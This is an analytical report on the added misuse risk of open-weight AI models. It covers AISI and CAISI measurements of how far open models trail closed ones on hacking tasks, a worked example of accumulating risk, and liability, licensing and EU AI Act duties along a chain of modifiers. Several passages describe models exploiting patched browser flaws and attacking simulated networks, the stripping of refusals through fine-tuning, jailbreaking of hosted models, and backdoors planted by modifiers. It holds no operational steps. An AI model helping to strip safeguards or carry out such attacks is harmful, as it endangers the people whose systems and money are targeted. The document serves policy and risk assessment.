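Leaving out the existing risk can change the result of an assessment. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from biology. Language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is already on the public internet, so a model that provides it may add little risk.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They thought none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though they didn't consider the studies wrong. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives, and Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

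### Software exploits, in 2024 and now

One example Kapoor and colleagues worked through was software that finds security flaws automatically. The threat came from lone hackers, small groups and states. These attackers already had good tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Attackers also have a built-in advantage, because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.

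Defenders had bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, and layers of protection, so one flaw was not enough to get through. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that the operator of a closed model could reliably spot such misuse, since looking for flaws is often legitimate work. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

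This conclusion depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The last assumption looks weaker now. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public before the updates containing them reached users, so anyone who read the code of a fix could learn what was wrong with the version people were still running.

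Applying the same steps to this narrower threat gives a more worrying result. Skilled people could already write such exploits by hand, so the existing risk isn't zero. Automatic updates, normally the main defence, can't help until the update ships, and a private copy of GLM-5.3 has no host who could block the work. In principle, the threat is fairly easy to defend against, because software makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

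Marginal risk is the difference a release makes, so an analyst would need to compare the $1,000 cost per exploit with the cost of getting the same exploit from a human expert, or from a hosted model that an attacker has tricked into helping. The analyst would also need to know how many attackers had the skill to use the exploit.

The method's results don't always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to sexual images of people who had not consented, and found a considerable marginal risk as early as 2024. People could already make such images in Photoshop, but open image models let them fine-tune a model on a particular person and share it with others who had no skill. Many of these models run on a laptop. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more realistic to act against the specialised variants and the websites that spread the images than to contain the general models.

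### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A release is unlikely to add much risk if people can already do the same things with another model. Researchers therefore measure the capability gap, which is how many months the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed models. They test the open model, find the earliest closed model with a similar score, and count the months between the two.

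The two government institutes, AISI and CAISI, have published several such estimates. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report one from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated another from a general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The newest is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

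| Tester and month (2026) | What the test covered | Open-weight model | Closed match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | Overall | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Frontier of about August 2025 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | Overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
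| AISI, July | 70 narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release |
| AISI, December | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

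AISI's 70 narrow tasks each test one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking a weak cipher. Someone with a technical background could do eighteen of them, while eight require ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as comparable closed models at every level of difficulty.

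The long task was to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model even then, so V4-Pro's gap on this task must be more than seven months.

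CAISI combines many tests into one score using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's charts, 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. The method can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for its overall scale. But each model gets only one ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at long programming jobs scores somewhere in between.

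In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the one success shows that Kimi K3 can take over a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it a foothold.

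On the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own run earlier that month had given GLM-5.2 about 21%, so a difference of two or three points means little. Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on the target in all 41 cases, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. This result is more telling than the total score because running arbitrary code is the stage that matters most to an attacker, and a model can earn points without reaching it, for example by making the program crash.

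Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, is a clear step up. AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on three new networks with better security, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, the security included real-time antivirus, and on one network Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. Neither model got through the hardest network.

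### Why the estimates differ

Subject matter accounts for some of the spread, though not in a consistent direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. Epoch AI's figures show the opposite, with a cyber gap of six to seven months in October and an average general gap of four months since January. The models and tests were different, and Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests. It is too early to say whether open models are especially strong or weak at hacking.

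Longer tasks seem to widen the gap. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on the network attack, where a model has to plan, remember what it has tried and recover from mistakes. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of the task. Mantell and Stewart describe a similar pattern outside hacking. When Epoch AI gave models realistic jobs from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

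The choice of benchmark can make the gap vanish altogether. On one set of competition mathematics problems in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. These problems are now too easy to separate the models. Programming shows a subtler effect:

| Programming test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
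| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on PortBench, CAISI's private one. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, whereas nobody outside CAISI has seen the private ones. But PortBench is also harder, which by itself would spread the scores out. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

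Benchmarks also become outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that measuring every past model with one fixed set is a mistake because each benchmark is a product of its time. A test from 2024 now shows little except that newer models pass it. AISI had to compromise by using 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new results with old ones, but it got the same closed-model matches when it ran all 96 with a larger token limit.

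An open model's measured lag behind closed models depends as much on the dates used as on the scores. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because another 29 days had passed and the model had not changed. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months counts back from October, and counting from GLM-5.3's launch in August would make it about two months shorter. Raschka also counts from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, though its developer may have had it for months by then.

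These findings suggest that the best open-weight models are roughly two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. It is less certain that the gap is closing. AISI measured a narrower gap in mid-2026 than in 2025, but judges that it has broadly held since. Raschka's figures for the gap vary, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December.

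### The gap as preparation time

AISI sees the gap as a period in which defenders can prepare. They can use the best closed models before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. For a software company, preparing means getting access to the closed model, using it to find flaws in its own products, fixing them, and getting customers to install the fixes. It finishes in time only if:

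time to get access + time to find and fix flaws + time for customers to update < capability gap

If the gap is five months, and the company waits one month for access and spends two on the fixes, customers who update within a month are safe a month before the open model appears. A hospital that needs four months to approve changes to its equipment remains exposed for two months after the model appears. Much of the delay is administrative, and a better model can do little to shorten it.

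Limited access is also a weak point. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners five months before an open-weight model matched it on AISI's networks. Other organisations had only the filtered version, Fable 5, to prepare with, though they could still benefit when the partners fixed widely used software.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to invest in defences that use AI and in basic security, such as updating promptly and closing unused accounts. The basics matter because most networks are easier to attack than they need to be. Lee's Firefox result complicates this advice, because defenders who use AI to find hundreds of flaws will publish hundreds of fixes, and attackers can use each fix to locate the flaw it repairs. If flaws are found faster but updates aren't installed faster, users could be worse off for a while.

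A single number also oversimplifies the window. Attackers who can jailbreak a hosted model don't have to wait for an open one. Windows also overlap, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. A few months may be enough to patch a browser but not to develop a vaccine. AISI's figures cover only hacking, so both the gap and the remedy may differ for biology.

### Five acceptable releases

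Bengio and colleagues point out that when each release is compared with what is already available, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose there are 100 serious attacks of some kind each year, and a government accepts any release that would raise the current number by less than 10%. If five developers release models one after another and each model raises the number by 8%, the government accepts all five, and attacks rise to about 147 a year.

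| Release | Attacks a year afterwards | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 108 | 8% | 8% |
| Second | 117 | 8% | 17% |
| Third | 126 | 8% | 26% |
| Fourth | 136 | 8% | 36% |
| Fifth | 147 | 8% | 47% |

Every release passes the test, but attacks end up almost 50% more common. If a developer had released a model as capable as the fifth without the earlier releases, the government would have rejected it.

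The marginal figure does correctly measure what withholding one model would achieve. Once four models are out, nobody can recall them, so withholding the fifth prevents about 11 attacks a year, not 47. It would be unfair to hold the fifth developer responsible for the whole increase. The mistake is to use the marginal figure as a measure of the total risk we are taking on.

The example also leaves out defence. If defenders cut attacks by 5% after each release, the total after five releases is about 114, up from 100. If they cut attacks by 8%, the total falls slightly below 100. Whether small increases accumulate therefore depends on what defenders do with their preparation time, which is very hard to forecast.

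Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies are about to publish equally capable models in the same week. Each can truthfully argue that its own release will add almost no risk, because the other's model will be available anyway. Both go ahead, and the risk rises. Neither release seems to have caused the increase, but it would not have happened if both companies had waited.

Comparison with the best closed models can hide a rise in the same way, because a steady gap of five months means that open models are improving as fast as closed ones. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. None of the models in these measurements did, so none would have qualified, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out attacks that open models of a year earlier could not.

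One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, then works out what language models add. This would catch the 47%. The method gets harder to apply each year because nearly everyone who commits or investigates cybercrime now has access to language models, so old frequencies become a poor guide to what would have happened without them.

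### What to compare a release with

Whether a single release appears to add risk can also depend on the alternative it is compared with. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the V8 benchmark. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's tests, so by that comparison Kimi K3 adds nothing. But UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and the public can't use them in that state. If the safeguards held an ordinary attacker to, say, 10%, Kimi K3 would add 22 points. Compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, it adds 8 points.

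The sensible comparison is with the best tool that a particular attacker could really have used:

added capability = what the new model lets the attacker do − what the best available alternative already did

The difference is 8 points for someone with a copy of GLM-5.2. Someone who can reliably jailbreak a strong hosted model may gain nothing, and someone who can't run GLM-5.2 probably can't run the much larger Kimi K3 either. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and recommend checking how well its safeguards work. Comparing a release with closed models whose filters are off makes the opposite mistake of treating the safeguards as worthless. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with both open and closed models, which at least lets readers see how much the choice of comparison matters.

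Some critics of open release would drop the comparison and ask only whether a model can help someone do harm. This avoids the problem of accumulating increases, but it greatly overstates the effect of one release. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions about dangerous pathogens, and a patient person with a search engine answers 85%. Reporting only the 90% counts a great deal of already public knowledge as the model's contribution. By the same standard, a university library would be a serious hazard. A government that acted on such figures could block useful models while preventing few attacks.

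Any comparison also goes out of date. Tse and colleagues note that people can fine-tune a model after release, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the safeguards are weak, as with DeepSeek-R1. They suggest deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that their framework is enough to decide whether to release a model. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or what people lose if the developer keeps the weights private. A model that makes attacks 8% more common might still be worth publishing if it helps enough hospitals and security teams, but someone would have to measure those benefits as carefully as the increase in attacks.

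## Responsibility after a model has been modified and passed on

When someone uses an open-weight model to cause harm, several people and companies have often worked on it since its developer published it. Each controlled part of what happened, and most never dealt with one another. The person who did the harm carries most of the blame but is often the hardest to find. As of December 2026, the clearest legal duties fall on companies that train very large models and companies that sell products built on them, while those who work on a model between those two stages have few legal duties.

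### From the developer to the person who does harm

In a hypothetical case set in the European Union, a developer publishes a 70-billion-parameter model that refuses most requests to write scam messages. A small firm fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of sales conversations, which makes it more persuasive and accidentally weakens its refusals. A volunteer compresses the result to 4 bits and uploads it to the platform that already hosts the other two versions. A start-up builds the compressed version into an email-writing app, and one of its customers uses the app to trick a pensioner out of €20,000.

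| Party | What it knew | What it could have prevented | What it can be made to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Its own test results, and that others would modify the model | Some misuse, by filtering data, testing harder or withholding the weights | Documents and, for the largest models, risk management; rarely the fraud itself |
| Fine-tuner | Its data and its purpose | The weaker refusals, by testing for them | Carelessness, if the victim can prove it |
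| Compressor | Where the file came from | Very little, apart from passing on warnings | Almost nothing |
| Hosting platform | The uploaders' descriptions and any complaints | Further downloads from its own site | Ignoring a valid notice of illegal content |
| Application company | Its customer's account and messages | This use of its app, with filters, monitoring and bans | Its product and its own carelessness |
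| User | The whole plan | All of it | Fraud, and repaying the money |

Apart from the fraudster, only the application company could see the messages. If the fraudster had downloaded the compressed file and run it at home, no one else could have seen them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, points out that a platform has similar powers if it also runs models for its users.

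Partnership on AI also distinguishes misuse from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed decisions. The fine-tuner in this example was reckless at worst. It had no reason to want weaker refusals, but fine-tuning on harmless data is known to weaken them, and it didn't check whether this had happened. If it had removed the refusals on purpose and labelled the model "uncensored", it would have known what it was passing on.

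Hosted models can also have long supply chains, but Casper and colleagues note that these models tend to be developed more centrally. Open-weight models more often go through many rounds of modification, in several countries. Anyone who modifies a model can introduce a harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Those who later modify or use the model may not know it is there.

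### The problem of many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. On the view of blame she used, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. But when many people build a system, those whose actions led directly to a harm are often not those who made the important decisions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies this argument to machine learning.

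Nissenbaum found that many people contribute to a program, at several levels. No single person in a company makes every decision about it. Separate teams write some parts and borrow others from outside, and the finished program depends on other software and on hardware. Cooper and colleagues add that a company can now use a ready-made trained model, which is itself the work of many people.

In the fraud case, the fine-tuner helped cause the harm but only wanted a better sales assistant. The developer could foresee that somebody would commit fraud with its model, but not who or how. A basic condition for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, is that the person could have influenced the event. All six parties meet this condition to some degree. But five of them can reply that the fraudster would have committed the fraud without them,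 since Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives.

In many legal systems, a court can hold several wrongdoers liable for the whole of the same loss, so having more parties doesn't necessarily reduce responsibility. The difficulty is mostly practical, because the victim has to identify each party and prove its fault separately. A pensioner who lost €20,000 would probably have to spend more than they could recover to investigate a developer in one country, a fine-tuner in another and an anonymous volunteer.

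Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's argument with the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. An accountable actor has an enforceable duty to explain itself to a "forum", such as a court or regulator, that can question, judge and perhaps punish it. The pensioner may never learn that a model wrote the emails, in which case no forum will question anyone about the model. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through the chain as a solvable technical problem. That seems right where the parties have kept records, but a pseudonymous volunteer may have kept none.

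Another of Nissenbaum's four barriers is "ownership without liability", in which software companies keep their rights in a product while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Most licences for open-weight models do the same.

### What the licences require

A permissive licence, such as the MIT or Apache licence, lets people use, change, sell and pass on a model for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice and meet a few similar conditions. It also disclaims liability. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result does not breach such a licence by doing so.

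Other licences, such as Meta's Llama licence and the "responsible AI licences" that some research groups use, contain acceptable-use terms that forbid uses such as fraud, harassment or weapons development. Partnership on AI says that these terms can be vague or conflict with one another, and that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce them. It adds that they depart from the open-source norm of allowing any use, so they may push people towards models with fewer restrictions and perhaps fewer safeguards.

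Some companies write their own terms, mostly to protect their income. The licence that Kimi publishes with Kimi K3 starts with a broad permission to use, modify and sell the model, and then sets these conditions:

- Users must keep the copyright notice and comply with applicable laws.
- A company that sells access to language models, and whose group has had revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
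- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

The second and third conditions don't apply to purely internal use, or to people who use the model through Moonshot or its certified partners. The licence has no list of forbidden uses and no termination clause. If the start-up in the example had used Kimi K3, it would not have needed an agreement, because selling an email app with a built-in model doesn't count as selling access to the model. The fraudster would have breached the licence by breaking the law, but the breach would add very little to their liability for the fraud.

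These terms have grown since Kimi K2, whose July 2025 licence added only the display requirement to the MIT licence (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot no longer calls the K3 licence a modified MIT licence, and it describes the model as "open weight", never as open source. Mistral also restricts use of its coding model Devstral 2, whose "modified MIT" licence, Willison notes, withholds all rights from companies above a revenue cap.

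The newsletter Interconnected calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. This probably makes the clause easy to enforce, since large hosts advertise which models they offer, have assets and lawyers, and want to stay on good terms with the developer. When the weights came out, seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. This is consistent with their having signed agreements but doesn't prove it.

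### What a developer can do about a breach

If someone breaks a licence condition, the developer can argue that its permission no longer covers them and ask a court to order them to stop or to pay damages. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted that breaking the conditions of a free software licence can be copyright infringement. This may not work for weights, because copyright generally protects human authorship and a training run sets the weights automatically. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law. A contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a friend may not have done so.

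Meta's Llama licence lets Meta end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta cannot delete the user's copy or check that the user has deleted it.

None of this helps against someone the developer can't identify. A lawsuit needs a defendant and some evidence, and the developer usually can't find out who is running a model at home or what they are doing with it. A court can sometimes order a platform or an internet provider to reveal who is behind an account or address, but the developer first has to connect a particular harm to that account or address. The threat of a copyright claim is also unlikely to deter a fraudster who already risks prison.

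There is little evidence on how well users comply with acceptable-use terms, because nobody can observe most use. There also seems to be no public record of a developer successfully suing someone for harmful use of downloaded weights. Partnership on AI suggests that enforcement may need new sources of funding. This makes sense because a developer would pay the whole cost of a lawsuit, while most of the benefit would go to potential victims. The terms probably do influence companies whose lawyers read them.

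### Removal by hosting platforms

A platform can act much faster than a court because it only has to delete a file. In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about. Hosts must give people a way to report such content, and they lose the protection if they know of it and fail to act promptly. These rules work reasonably well for a model built to make child abuse images. A language model that doesn't refuse requests is not in itself illegal in most places, so the platform's own rules determine whether it stays up. Hugging Face evidently tolerates many such models, since thousands there are openly labeled "uncensored".

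Partnership on AI recommends that platforms provide structured complaint forms, check whether a model's documentation is complete, and publish a list of the licences they will enforce when a developer requests removal. Platforms could also make a model harder to find, suspend its uploader or report serious cases to the police. These suggestions are not binding. Checking every model before publication would catch more problems, but it would slow down people who upload new versions every day and might make the platform look more like a publisher than a neutral host.

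Sanctions depend on user accounts, so they affect uploaders much more than downloaders. Removing models can still have a large effect on casual users, because downloads on Hugging Face are so concentrated that taking down a few popular repositories would remove the versions most people find first. But determined users can upload a file again under another name or move elsewhere, as offenders did with the abuse models that the IWF found on the dark web.

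### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on what model developers owe to others. A "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, a category that in practice covers most foundation models, must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Under the European Commission's (2025) interpretation of these rules, in guidelines from July 2025, the developer, not the platform, is the provider when it uploads its model to somebody else's platform.

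Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data. To qualify for these exemptions, providers must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment.

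The European Commission does not consider a licence open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires additional permission above a certain number of users. It also rules out licences that require a separate commercial licence for particular uses, so Kimi K3's hosting clause would probably disqualify that model's licence. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions, so its standard is more lenient on this point than the Open Source Initiative's.

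The exemption doesn't apply if the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must then tell the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Good safeguards don't remove a model from this category. By the usual estimate of training compute, Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token, would pass 10^25 operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Reflection trained another model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens, so Kimi K3 is very likely over the threshold.

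These duties last for the model's whole life, which suits a hosted model much better than an open one, because a provider can't change copies that other people hold. Protecting the weights against theft also has little point once anyone can download them.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the fine-tuning took 4.2 × 10^19:

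threshold = 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10^24 operations

threshold ÷ fine-tuning = 2.1 × 10^24 ÷ 4.2 × 10^19 = 50,000

The fine-tuner would have to do the same job 50,000 times to reach the threshold. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $2.9 million, compared with about $58 for one job.

If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. For the example model, the fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, still roughly 800 times the compute used for fine-tuning. The fixed threshold would rarely apply to well-documented open models, because anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can estimate the original compute.

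Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3. At the training speed of an H100, that is at most about 3 × 10^21 operations, or a thousandth of the fixed threshold for a model with systemic risk. The modification still greatly changed what the model would do for a criminal.

The Commission has some room to deal with this, because the one-third rule is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a volunteer who publishes an uncensored model today can reasonably expect not to count as a provider.

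The high threshold also benefits the thousands of people who adapt models to small languages or specialised jobs, few of whom could handle a regulator's paperwork. The European Commission accepts that few current modifications reach the threshold and describes it as forward-looking. The threshold may matter more as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, which probably took more chip time than pretraining for Beam. A company that did as much reinforcement learning on somebody else's model could well become its provider. Its documentation duties would cover only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, it would also take on the systemic-risk duties.

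A developer can pass its duties to a company that uses its model. If the developer clearly prohibits distribution and use of the model in the EU, and a company builds it into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A start-up could then become responsible for documenting a model it had no part in training.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL warns its members not to mistake the delays to other parts of the Act for a general slowdown in enforcement. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

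### The new ban on abusive image systems

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December. The ban divides responsibility between developer and user more explicitly than the rest of the Act.

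Under the amended articles, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended for making such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. A "deployer", meaning someone who uses a system under their own authority, breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

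The explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. If people get round the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. So the EU doesn't expect the publisher of an open model to take measures that only a host can take, but the publisher still can't ignore misuse that was predictable before release.

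The ban has gaps, however. It covers AI systems, and it is unclear whether a small add-on file that makes an image model depict a particular woman is a system or only part of one. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so making such pictures at home is mainly a matter for criminal law.

The same amendments changed the rules for companies that build high-risk systems, such as some medical or recruitment tools. These companies need a written agreement with their suppliers about the information and technical help the suppliers will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how this will work when a company has downloaded the model and the developer doesn't know the company exists. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so there is some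 time to work this out.

### Product liability, state laws and the courts

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't provide compensation for victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if it was not careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the software, not the volunteers who wrote it.

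This exclusion clearly protects a student who publishes a fine-tuned open-weight model as a hobby. It is much less clear that it protects a company like Alibaba, which releases models for free partly to support its cloud business. A developer with a custom licence like Moonshot's may not qualify as a supplier of free software at all. The start-up that sells the email app is clearly a manufacturer.

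The pensioner would still get nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost to fraud. A model that writes a persuasive email is also not obviously defective, since most customers want it to do that. The directive would be more useful to a patient injured by a medical app's wrong advice.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law applies to openly released models because its definition of deploying a model includes letting others modify or copy it. New York's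 RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Neither state law gives victims of misuse a right to sue. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations also excludes most open-weight models. Training the example model took about one-sixteenth of that amount, and even Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach it, although later training also counts toward the total.

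Courts have said little about released weights. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), an English judge held that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because the model doesn't store them. The judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point. A week later, a Munich court reached a different result in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. Both rulings concern what the weights contain, not who is liable when somebody misuses them.

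No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer that only publishes a model's weights is liable for what a stranger does with them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) raised a related question about a hosted chatbot. The mother of a teenager who had died by suicide brought the case, and a federal judge in Florida let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether Google was liable. Google had also allegedly been closely involved in building the product, unlike a developer that only publishes weights.

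### Whether the first developer should pay

Supporters of holding the base developer liable argue that it is best placed to prevent harm. Only the developer can filter the data before pretraining, and it can test the model before anyone else has a copy. A precaution at that stage carries over to every later version unless someone undoes it, whereas thousands of modifiers would each have to take their own. The developer is also usually easier to find than a volunteer or a fraudster, and better able to pay damages or buy insurance.

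The argument for holding the original developer responsible is stronger for some harms than for others. Filtering training data can limit a model's ability to help with biological weapons, at least in small models. Developers have no comparable way to stop a model from helping with fraud, because writing a scam email takes the same skills as writing an honest one. Making the developer pay for fraud would mostly shift the cost to the developer without preventing much fraud.

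Opponents reply that a developer can't foresee every modification and can't stop any of them. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2023 that liability for downstream harm could discourage developers from releasing open models. A developer that gives a model away receives only a small part of its benefits, but under full liability it would pay for all the harm.

Suppose a model brings its users $50 million in benefits and its developer $5 million in cloud sales, while misuse costs victims $10 million. Precautions costing $200,000 would prevent $2 million of that harm.

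| Legal rule | What the developer pays | Developer's gain or loss from release | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | +$5 million | Publish without precautions |
| Liable only if careless | $0.2 million | +$4.8 million | Publish with precautions |
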